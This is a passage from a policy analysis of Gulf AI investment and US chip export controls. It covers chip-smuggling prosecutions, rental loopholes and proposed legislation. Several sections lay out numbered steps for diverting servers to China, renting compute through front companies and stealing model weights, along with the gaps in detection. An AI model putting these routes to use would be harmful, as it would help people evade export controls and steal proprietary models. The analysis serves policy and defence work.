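Defenders of Gulf investment can point out that state money is common in AI. Two Singaporean state investors, GIC and Temasek, also took part in Anthropic's May 2026 round, which GIC co-led. Anthropic has dozens of investors, so none has much power to threaten it. This is a good answer to the fear that MGX controls Anthropic, but it is less reassuring about MGX's purposes, because Sheikh Tahnoon's other posts let him use a relationship with an AI developer in more ways than a pension fund can.

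The claim that refusing the money would hand the lead to less careful rivals is harder to test. MGX backs OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so Anthropic's acceptance did not keep Gulf money from its competitors, though a refusal might have given them slightly more. MGX's money, estimated at $5 billion to $14 billion, would be at most a tenth of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October 2026, even if Anthropic had received all of it by then. Anthropic could probably have managed without it, though Amodei could not have known that in July 2025. Every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if all of them act on it, none will refuse the money.

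The argument also assumes that Anthropic would use a lead more carefully than others. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, thought it played down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow its development unless the rest of the industry did. Companies write prospectuses for investors, so this one may understate Anthropic's caution, but it gives little support to the idea that Anthropic's success justifies taking money it would otherwise refuse.

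The claim that control documents matter more than shareholder lists holds up well for Anthropic. Its charter leaves MGX with almost no formal power, and no Gulf company is known to host its models. The claim is much weaker for OpenAI, because OpenAI's charter can limit what MGX does as a shareholder but not what G42 does as the owner of OpenAI's building at Stargate UAE. If MGX sold all its OpenAI shares, control of the electricity there would not change.

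## How chips or computing time could reach China through the Gulf

A Chinese company could benefit from American chips in the Gulf by having them shipped to China, renting them from abroad, stealing a model stored on them, or learning from the people who run them. American prosecutors have brought several large chip-smuggling cases but named no Gulf data centre in the best-documented ones. This is limited reassurance, because until recently G42 had no large stock of its own chips to lose. According to *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (Bhakta, 2026), Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said on 6 May 2026 that none of the chips promised to G42 had arrived. The first batch arrived later that month.

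### Shipping the chips out

Moving chips from a Gulf data centre to China would take roughly four steps:

1. The operator or an insider records servers as faulty, surplus or transferred to another site.
2. A freight company collects them, and someone repacks them as ordinary computer parts.
3. A trading company sends them through a third country, so that no document shows a direct shipment to China.
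4. A Chinese broker sells them to a company that installs them.

Under American law, shipping the chips on from Abu Dhabi to China is a re-export, which needs a licence even if the chips reached Abu Dhabi without one. BIS reviews applications for such licences with a presumption of denial.

The operator's software would detect a missing server within minutes, but that does not help if the operator is involved in the smuggling. Nvidia might notice if a chip's serial number appeared in a repair request from the wrong country. If auditors visited every six months, a theft would go unnoticed for three months on average, and longer if someone had prepared for the visit.

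### What prosecutors have found

The largest case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. Prosecutors say the servers went to Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes for China. They say at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

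The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to fool Super Micro's auditors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the auditors counted 2,107 servers. Before a US Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. One of them, the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun, agreed in November to plead guilty. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

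Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected the known cases and converted them into H100 equivalents. The largest after Super Micro is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that possibly none of the missing chips went to China.

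| Case | Quantity | Route | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | About 80,000 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia | One guilty plea; two defendants contesting the charges or at large |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Data centres in Malaysia | Press investigation, not a conviction |
| Hao Global, Houston | 1,776 chips | US warehouse that replaced Nvidia's labels | Plea deal |
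| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 older A100 chips | Alabama, Malaysia, Thailand | Four arrests in November 2025 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers | Taiwan to China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |
| Thai front companies | 750 servers, worth about $170 million | Thailand | Purchase failed |

Fortune (2025) reported the route in the Janford case. The buyer was a property company that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a property deal. In the Thai case, The Daily Signal reported that Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off investigators.

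The cases listed by Epoch AI add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of them from Super Micro and Megaspeed. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated the real total by the end of 2025 at 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power. That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that investigators had uncovered around a quarter of the trade, a rate Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. In an earlier study, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, but considered anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible.

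Trade statistics also point to Southeast Asia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Analysts could make the same comparison for the UAE each year without Abu Dhabi's cooperation, but it would miss servers that smugglers mislabelled both when exporting and importing them.

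In several of these cases, the chips never ran in the data centre of the company that had supposedly bought them. Chips shipped to the Gulf may therefore be most at risk of diversion between the port and the server room, before a data-centre auditor can count them.

### Dubai's trade with Russia and Iran

Controlled goods have long passed through the UAE. The network of the Pakistani nuclear engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan shipped centrifuge parts for Libya through Dubai until 2003, when Western governments intercepted one of its cargoes. According to press reports of Russian customs records, microchip shipments from the UAE to Russia rose from less than $2 million in 2021 to about $24 million in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. Elizabeth Rosenberg, a US Treasury official, said in March 2023 that Emirati companies had sent Russia more than $5 million in controlled American goods over five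 months.

The trade with Iran is older. The United States has repeatedly sanctioned companies in the UAE for buying parts for Iranian weapons, including in April 2025 over drone components.

Emirati authorities have acted, though often under pressure. The UAE passed an export control law in 2007, while Washington was considering special restrictions on countries that goods passed through too easily. It replaced that law in 2021. When American, British and European officials visited together in 2023 to complain about Russia, the UAE answered that it followed UN sanctions and monitored exports of goods with military uses. It has no legal duty to enforce American or European sanctions.

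This history is only a rough guide to what might happen to AI servers. Most of the microchips sent to Russia were probably cheap parts that fit in a suitcase, while a server rack weighs more than a tonne and its manufacturer knows who ordered it. AI chips also cost much more, so $24 million would buy only about 830 at the price of G42's first chips.

Iran's attacks in 2026 gave Abu Dhabi its own reason to stop supplies to Iran. Abu Dhabi has no such reason to act against China, its largest trading partner, but Washington is trying to create one. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule in force since 19 November, the US Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export status.

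### Renting under another name

A Chinese developer could disguise itself as an acceptable customer in five steps:

1. The developer finds or sets up a company in Dubai or Singapore whose papers show no Chinese parent.
2. The company rents computing time from a data centre, or from a reseller that has already rented it.
3. The data centre checks the company's registration and gives it login details.
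4. Engineers in China connect through a server in Dubai, so that their traffic appears local.
5. When training ends, they download the finished model and close the account.

The November rule limits Chinese customers to about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. The limit also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators must check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership.

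BIS counts "linked data centers" together, according to Morrison Foerster, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among connected sites. Sites that share no work or data may each have their own allowance. On this reading, if the UAE built 20 separate sites, as in the earlier dispersal example, Chinese customers could lawfully rent the equivalent of about 15,000 H100s.

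The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos a user sees. The exemption spares online shops and social media companies, but the same chips can train other models. A data centre's operator would therefore need to know both who a Chinese video company was and what it was running.

The operator's sales and billing staff would have the best chance of noticing a disguised customer, perhaps within days if they asked who owned the company and where its money came from. If they did not ask, the work might end before anyone noticed. American officials would usually need a tip or access to the logs to find out.

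There are few precedents for prosecuting this kind of rental because it was generally legal when Epoch AI published its report in April 2026, as long as neither the customer nor the purpose was restricted. BIS now says that some earlier arrangements already broke its rules, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. So the lack of prosecutions does not show that Chinese companies seldom rented chips, in the Gulf or elsewhere.

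### Copying a model

To steal a model's weights, a thief would need to:

1. Gain access to the machines that hold the weights, by hacking, bribery or entering the building.
2. Find an unencrypted copy, or the keys to an encrypted one.
3. Send the files out over the network or carry them out on a disk.
4. Run the model on chips elsewhere.

The copying itself can be very fast. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a 10-gigabit connection, that takes:

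8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

If the operator capped outgoing traffic from those machines at one megabyte per second, the same theft would take nearly 12 days, giving security staff much longer to notice it. A cap would not stop someone from carrying the data out on a disk.

The developer's security team would probably be the first to notice that a model had been stolen, if anyone did. A thief would copy the model and leave the original in place, so the developer might learn of the theft only when a suspiciously similar model appeared months later. There is no public evidence of such a theft from a Gulf data centre.

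American export rules protect model weights less than they protect chips. The November rule deleted the Biden administration's special control on model weights, which nobody had enforced. The American government can still prosecute the theft of trade secrets, if it can catch the thief, and restrict exports that it knows will support weapons or military intelligence. Since May 2025 BIS has also warned that it may blacklist foreign companies that train models for such purposes on behalf of Chinese parties, even if they broke no export rule, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

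### Staff and partners

People can also pass on knowledge without copying a model. An engineer might photograph a network design, describe how a developer recovers from failed training runs, or share a password with a former colleague. A maintenance company working in several clients' data centres could do the same.

American law sometimes treats telling a foreigner about controlled technology as an export to that person's country. An American engineer in Abu Dhabi could need a licence to explain to a Chinese colleague how to manufacture an advanced chip. Much of the practical knowledge needed to run a large cluster probably falls outside this control, so employment contracts and trade-secret law have to cover it.

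The best-documented recent case took place at Google in California. Prosecutors said Linwei Ding, an engineer, began uploading confidential files about the company's AI computers to a personal account in May 2022, while building ties with Chinese technology companies. He copied text into a notes application and saved it as PDFs, which helped him avoid Google's security systems. Google discovered an upload in December 2023, about 19 months after the first. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

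Google had one of the most capable security teams in the world, and a nearby court could try him. In the Gulf, an American developer would also depend on the local operator to report a suspect and on local police to seize the suspect's devices. Those police might act quickly against an ordinary thief, but they would have a conflict of interest if the suspect were passing material to their own government, as the Saudi agents at Twitter did.

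### Taking 5 percent of the chips, or renting them

The two finished buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus could hold about 64,000 chips. Suppose a disguised Chinese buyer wants 5 percent of them, or 3,200. It could have an insider ship them to China, or rent them where they are. A year of uninterrupted rental would provide:

3,200 chips × 24 hours × 365 days = 28 million chip-hours

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, on slower chips, to train its V3 model in 2024. The rental would supply at least ten times as much computing power.

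| | Ship 3,200 chips to China | Rent 3,200 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours in the first year | 23 million, if moving them takes 60 days | 28 million |
| Chip-hours over four years | 107 million | 28 million, unless the customer renews |
| Machines on site | About 44 racks missing | All present |
| Electricity | Falls by about 10 megawatts | Does not change |
| Records left | Freight papers, customs entries, serial numbers | Contract, payments, logins, usage logs |

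Renting out the chips is safer for the data centre's owner than shipping them to China and may pay better, although shipped chips are worth more to the Chinese buyer because it can keep them. At $29,000 each, the chips cost about $93 million. Epoch AI puts prices on China's grey market at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, so a one-off sale might bring in $140 million to $186 million. Renting them out at an assumed $3 per chip-hour would bring in $84 million a year, and the owner would still have the chips.

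A lawful customer would pay about the same rent, so the owner would gain financially from renting to a disguised customer only if that customer paid extra or the machines would otherwise stand idle. While computing power is scarce, deliberate cheating for money is therefore less likely than carelessness or a political favour. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, 3,200 of them would amount to more than four times the November threshold, so an operator that recognised the customer could not honestly treat the rental as too small to matter.

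### What the safeguards can detect

Counting is very effective against large removals. If 5 percent of the chips are missing, an auditor who picks 59 serial numbers at random from the supplier's list and asks to see each chip has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gone:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

The Super Micro replicas show why the auditor should not rely on stickers. He should have each machine perform a calculation or identify itself electronically, which a replica cannot do. Counting the machines would still not detect the rental of computing time on them.

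BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who can visit buyers, compare shipping papers and question local officials. The officer is well placed to investigate a trading company that has no warehouse or a shipment that never arrived, but would need far more time, access and technical help to examine thousands of customer accounts.

Chips can also help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets a maximum distance:

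distance ≤ round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 kilometres per millisecond

If a server in Abu Dhabi messages a chip and gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least 60 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location, because network congestion can also cause delay, and a chip that sends no reply may be switched off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that works along these lines, which customers could choose to install. A chip rented remotely by a user in Shenzhen would pass the test, since it would still be in Abu Dhabi.

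Customer screening is the safeguard best suited to rentals, but its record is mixed. Nvidia told CRN that the failed Thai purchase proved its "due diligence process works well" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). By October, US officials had reportedly found gaps in that process, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes a CBS News investigation in November, which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to others in Southeast Asia. A seller that checked only its immediate customer would have missed where those chips went next. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to its chief executive and board, according to EconoTimes.

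G42's own controls on American chips are called the Regulated Technology Environment. After the US and UAE governments met on 26 March 2026, the US State Department said these controls were "already operational", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also said G42 and its American partners were "exploring a common operating picture", a military term for one display that several organisations can watch at once. If this display is part of the monitoring system that Jacob Helberg described to Congress in February, that part was apparently still under discussion in the spring.

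A good version would show which chips were running, how much power they drew and which customer was using them. Officials could then see within minutes that 44 racks had gone offline, or notice that a small robotics company had suddenly rented 3,200 chips. But it would identify customers only by the names G42 had recorded. Someone would still have to trace a front company's payments and shareholders to find its owner, and monitor the data leaving the building to detect a stolen model.

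### Washington's own chip sales to China

In December 2025, while the United States was asking Gulf states to keep its chips from Chinese companies, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. On the same day, the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, its investigation of the Houston smuggling network (The Wire China, 2026).

The US Bureau of Industry and Security formally changed its policy on 15 January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China, but now considers applications case by case if the chip's processing performance is below 21,000 units and its memory speed is under a set limit. The H200, which has about the same processing performance as the H100, qualifies, but the GB300s that G42 buys do not.

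The exporter must have an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment. For each type of chip, the exporter may ship to China no more than half the processing power it has sold in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Iran, Russia and several other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise not to share the weights of models trained on them with undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

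The July rule for the UAE imposes none of these conditions on G42. Under the published rules, a cloud company in Shanghai buying H200s therefore has to disclose more about its customers than G42 does when it buys faster chips. G42 may have accepted similar duties in its separate arrangements with Washington, but those arrangements are not public.

Legal sales of H200s to China reduce the reward for smuggling them, at least while both governments allow the trade, but do little to reduce demand for newer chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so Chinese developers will probably still want Nvidia's best chips, and the Gulf is about to have many of them. The sales also make it harder for Washington to persuade Abu Dhabi to turn away Chinese companies, since an Emirati official could reasonably ask why he should refuse a company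 that had just received American chips at home.

The main answer is that licensing lets American officials know where the chips are going and who will use them. That would be more persuasive if BIS did not treat Chinese companies abroad more strictly than those in China. The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and for chips re-exported to China from other countries. A Chinese robotics company could therefore win approval for H200s in Shenzhen but expect a refusal for the same chips in Dubai. The distinction may make sense if officials worry that foreign subsidiaries are harder to watch, but it also gives a subsidiary in the Gulf a reason to hide its Chinese parent.

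On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reaffirmed the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad. In June, the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) clarified that this covers servers and other equipment containing the chips. The May guidance did not require honest data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. A Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary that had bought machines during the previous year's confusion could therefore keep running them if it had otherwise followed the rules.

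The November rule gives less leeway to data centres that sell computing time. Any that were already providing Chinese companies with significant computing power must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue. BIS will review each application on its merits, with no presumption of refusal. Applications from the Gulf would give Washington its first official count of how much computing power Chinese companies openly rent there, though the count would not include customers who had successfully hidden their identity.

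## Conditions proposed for computing power in the Gulf

The Emirati government and G42 can now buy AI chips without licences, so Washington would need a new rule or law to attach conditions to most of those purchases. Congress was close to passing such a law in early December 2026. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly lost his job over a reported relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that could not account for many of its chips. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Lawmakers from both parties responded by pushing four chip bills (*China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, The Korea Times, 2026).

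House and Senate leaders agreed to attach three of the bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) also reported. Darrell West of Brookings thinks President Trump would have to sign the defence bill because he wants its money for the Iran war, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, so the details could still change.

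All of these bills are about China. Two of them, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, would also affect the Gulf, partly by making exports there easier.

### Publishing the security terms

The Commerce Department has never published the security terms it set for G42 and Humain in 2025. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls for publishing them and also for a standard delivery timetable, because chips lose value while companies wait for them. The American Security Project's *The United States' Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* calls for clearer terms to protect against leaks of data and technology to China, though no law requires what either paper proposes.

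Publication would help outsiders recognise a violation. It would place little burden on the Commerce Department, though the department would have less room to settle problems quietly and would need to withhold details that might help an intruder.

The proposal has been less useful since July 2026, because G42's new purchases no longer come with licence conditions. Publication would now mostly reveal the rules for G42's first 35,000 chips, unless it also covered separate promises such as the company's monitoring system. It would be as useful as before for Humain, which still needs licences.

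### Location checks on every exported chip

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and Representative Bill Huizenga, its Republican sponsor, filed a version for the defence bill in June. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department 210 days to study the options and a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent to any foreign country. The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a periodic statement that all the chips are accounted for, or a signal confirming a chip's location.

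The duty would not depend on a licence, so it could apply to chips that the Emirati defence ministry buys under its open-ended approval. No other condition in the main chip bills would cover those chips. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user.

The draft leaves the commerce secretary a lot of discretion. He could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and accept statements from any company he considers reliable, which might let G42 vouch for its own chips. He could also waive the requirements on grounds of competitiveness and security after notifying Congress. The draft would not require a kill switch, so the department might learn that a chip had moved without being able to turn it off. The mechanism would only have to detect chips "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", so it need not reveal remote rentals.

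The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for American audits, as Faisal reports. That makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible for cooperative customers, though smugglers would try to disable the software or feed it false information.

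Enforcement is expected to cost little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031, which is about the price of 410 of the chips G42 received in its first order. The estimate covers regulations, licence applications, reports and the search for unlicensed exporters, but it does not list on-site inspections of data centres. BIS was already short of staff, and the American Security Project notes that the bureau had layoffs in 2025 and lost $20 million from its budget.

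### Most chips at home, under American control

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators, and got it into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Most of the act restricts sales to China. It would also let American companies that BIS designates as "trusted" send chips without a licence to any country outside the arms-embargo group, as long as they or their subsidiaries kept ownership and control of the chips. In return, the companies would have to meet security standards, screen customers, undergo annual audits or provide attestations, and keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

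This would loosen the current rules for Saudi Arabia and Qatar. If xAI became a trusted company, it could fill its planned Saudi data centre without seeking BIS approval for each shipment. The bill limits ownership by investors from China and other "countries of concern" to 10 percent but sets no limit for Gulf investors, so Humain's investment in xAI would not be an obstacle.

G42 would probably not qualify even if it became an American company, because most of its chips would be in Abu Dhabi. BIS would have to consider extending the scheme to some allied countries, but the April text defines those countries by their status on 1 January 2026, six months before the UAE's upgrade. G42 could still use its existing approval for as long as it lasted.

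The requirement to keep half of a company's computing power at home is fairly weak. Suppose four American companies filled the whole Abu Dhabi campus, with 400,000 chips each. If they had no other foreign sites, each would need only 400,000 chips in the United States, for a worldwide total of 800,000. Under the repealed Diffusion Rule's 7 percent limit, each would have needed about 5.7 million worldwide.

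Just Security suggested a stricter link in 2025, making each new batch of chips for the Gulf depend on equal progress on construction in the United States, because companies with an easy alternative abroad might stop pressing for faster permits and more electricity at home. Outsiders could roughly check either condition from company accounts and power use. To enforce the bill's version, BIS would withdraw a company's trusted status, which would bring it into conflict with one of the largest companies in America.

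Another possibility is to keep the weights of the most capable models in the United States, which would protect them from a host that seized or secretly copied its tenants' machines. No export rule requires this, since BIS deleted its special control on weights in November. The commercial cost might be modest, because chatbot users would hardly notice the added delay. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometres from the American east coast, so a signal through optical fibre needs at least 110 milliseconds for the round trip. But Emirati ministries may insist on local processing, and only the developer would know for certain where it had put every copy.

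Washington could also allow only American companies to operate data centres with advanced chips, a condition Howard Lutnick described to lawmakers in June 2025. This would put American managers, who are subject to US courts, between the host and its customers. The condition has never been a general rule, and BIS's approval of G42 is inconsistent with it. The operator would do most of the enforcing and would risk offending the government that supplies its electricity.

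### Sudan, and a vote in Congress

After the UAE's assurance on arms failed to resolve concerns about Sudan, Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs introduced the Stand Up for Sudan Act in 2025. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would ban American arms sales to the UAE until the president certified that the country was no longer supplying the RSF. The same condition could apply to chip sales, but neither the AI OVERWATCH Act nor the Chip Security Act includes it.

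Tying chip sales to the UAE's conduct in Sudan would address the weak punishment it has faced so far. Enforcing this condition would also risk more than enforcing any other, because Washington could lose Emirati investment and help against Iran. Cutting off only G42 and sparing American companies' sites would reduce the damage. Evidence would still arrive slowly, and a president whose family is in business with Sheikh Tahnoon would make the certification. Congress could shift the burden to the president by suspending sales automatically after an adverse finding by UN experts, unless he publicly waived the suspension.

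Giving Congress a say is meant to address the president's conflict of interest more directly. The House version of AI OVERWATCH would copy the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976, according to FDD Action (2026). Congress would have 30 days to review a proposed chip licence and could block it with a joint resolution. The Senate's April text required notice but no vote. Faisal reports that the negotiated version gives Congress 30 days to block licences.

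Past arms sales suggest that Congress would gain more from the information than from the vote. Congress has never stopped a sale by joint resolution, because the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

The larger problem in the Gulf's case is what would trigger a review. The Senate text covers licences for companies based in China and other countries of concern, including their subsidiaries in Dubai. It does not cover licences for Humain, and purchases by G42 or an Emirati ministry need no licence. To have a say over those purchases, Congress would need notice whenever BIS adds a company to its approved list or renews an approval, as it may for G42 in April 2027.

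| Condition | Status in early December 2026 | Failure it is meant to prevent | Can outsiders see compliance? | Who enforces it | Cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish security terms | Proposal | Secret or lenient terms | Publication yes; compliance only partly | Commerce Department | Little money; less room for quiet settlements |
| Location checks | Part of the defence bill negotiations | Smuggling | Physical location, if BIS shares results; rentals no | BIS, with help from chip makers | $12 million by 2031, plus any site inspections |
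| Keep half of computing power in the US | Condition for "trusted" companies in AI OVERWATCH | A large move offshore | Roughly, from accounts and power use | BIS | A dispute with a major American company |
| Keep the most capable models in the US | No rule | Theft or seizure of weights | Hardly at all | The developer; BIS if a new rule allowed it | Technical staff and access to developers' records |
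| US operators only | Not a general rule | Misuse by the host; disguised customers | Ownership yes; daily control less so | The operator, then BIS and US courts | Conflict with the host |
| Tie arms or chips to Sudan | Arms bill not passed; no equivalent in the main chip bills | Supplying the RSF | Slowly, through investigators | The president | Emirati investment and military help |
| Give Congress a say | In AI OVERWATCH, for countries of concern | Approvals for private or short-term reasons | Yes, if notices are public | Congress, subject to a veto | Delay, staff time and political capital |

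The physical checks are the easiest to enforce and verify, but they deal only with smuggling. Enforcing the conditions that concern a government's motives requires a president willing to quarrel with that government.

### Would strict conditions drive the Gulf to China?

The American Security Project argues that broad American controls gave China influence over AI in the Middle East. Defenders of the Gulf deals add that American companies would lose sales and a source of electricity, and that Abu Dhabi responds better to offers than to threats.

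China could not have replaced American chips on this scale in 2026. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips the following year. By published specifications, one of the GB300s that G42 buys does roughly three times as much work as a 910C, which gives:

35,000 GB300s × 3 = 105,000 Huawei chips, more than a sixth of the planned output

500,000 GB300s × 3 = 1.5 million Huawei chips, two and a half times the planned output

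Huawei could perhaps have matched G42's first licence by diverting chips from Chinese customers, but even exporting every chip it made would not have matched the UAE's reported yearly allowance. The Gulf's plentiful electricity would help Huawei somewhat, because buyers there can more easily tolerate less efficient chips.

Chinese developers were also short of computing power. A Reuters report carried by The Korea Times in November said they were trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity abroad before Washington tightened the rules. Nvidia has since stopped selling its licensed H200s to China, according to Faisal. A wider ban would leave Huawei with even more demand at home and fewer chips to offer Abu Dhabi. Beijing has denounced the proposed curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

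The argument is stronger for cloud services and AI models. Abu Dhabi's government services platform, TAMM, relies on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei's cloud division is helping the Saudi government build a data platform, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. Neither project needs half a million of the newest chips. But American strictness probably did not create this business, since Huawei announced its Saudi cloud region in February 2023, months before BIS extended its chip controls to the Gulf.

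Lost sales matter less while chips are scarce. FDD Action supports AI OVERWATCH partly because American companies are already competing for them, and a chip that G42 did not receive would probably go to another buyer. Electricity is a better reason for building in the Gulf, and the proposal for trusted companies would preserve access to that electricity without giving the host control of the chips.

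G42's break with Huawei is the best evidence that inducements work, but it also shows the value of withholding the reward until the other side has acted. A 2025 proposal in Lawfare would use continued chip supplies in the same way. The Gulf states would limit their investments in Chinese chip and AI companies and replace Chinese cloud services in government. In exchange, they would get chips and partnerships, such as joint projects to build data centres in poorer countries, modelled on Microsoft and G42's investment in Kenya.

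Such conditions would need careful wording, since G42's shares in Chinese firms moved to another of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies. Washington would also need to offer the UAE a new reward, because BIS granted the biggest one in July. It still has more to offer Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

### Would limits on frontier training reach the Gulf?

Some proposals would restrict the training of the most powerful models everywhere, for reasons unrelated to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a US law for leading AI developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

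The Gulf will soon have enough computing power for this to matter. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi held 64,000 GB300s, each performing about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second and doing useful work 40 percent of the time, they would reach that line in:

10²⁶ ÷ (64,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

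In a 90-day waiting period they could pass it about five times over.

**An American company's site abroad.** Congress can regulate what American companies do in other countries, but US courts generally assume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. A law that regulates developers and explicitly covers foreign sites would therefore bind OpenAI in Abu Dhabi as it does in Texas, but a law that regulates data centres on American soil would not. Congress would also need to mention subsidiaries, since many US sanctions do not bind foreign companies that Americans own or control, though those on Iran do. Evaluators could read the training records at OpenAI's offices, but would need Emirati consent to inspect the machines.

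**A Gulf-owned site with American chips.** Amodei's proposals would not automatically bind G42, an Emirati company. Washington would have to rely on export law, which can treat a change in a chip's use, even within the same country, as a transfer that needs permission. BIS might use this rule to require approval for large training runs, though G42 could argue that a new run doesn't change the chip's use. The Remote Access Security Act, the fourth of the bills before Congress, would strengthen the Commerce Department's powers over rented computing, but it is aimed at Chinese customers. An explicit condition on future sales would be simpler, but it would cover chips G42 already had only if G42 agreed.

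Washington's control over models that a Gulf state trains itself depends on what the state needs from Americans. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon 180B model on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. A US law could have required Amazon to report or refuse the job. If an Emirati ministry trained a model on its own chips in its own building, Congress could still forbid American engineers to help and BIS could refuse new chips, but neither measure would stop a training run already under way.

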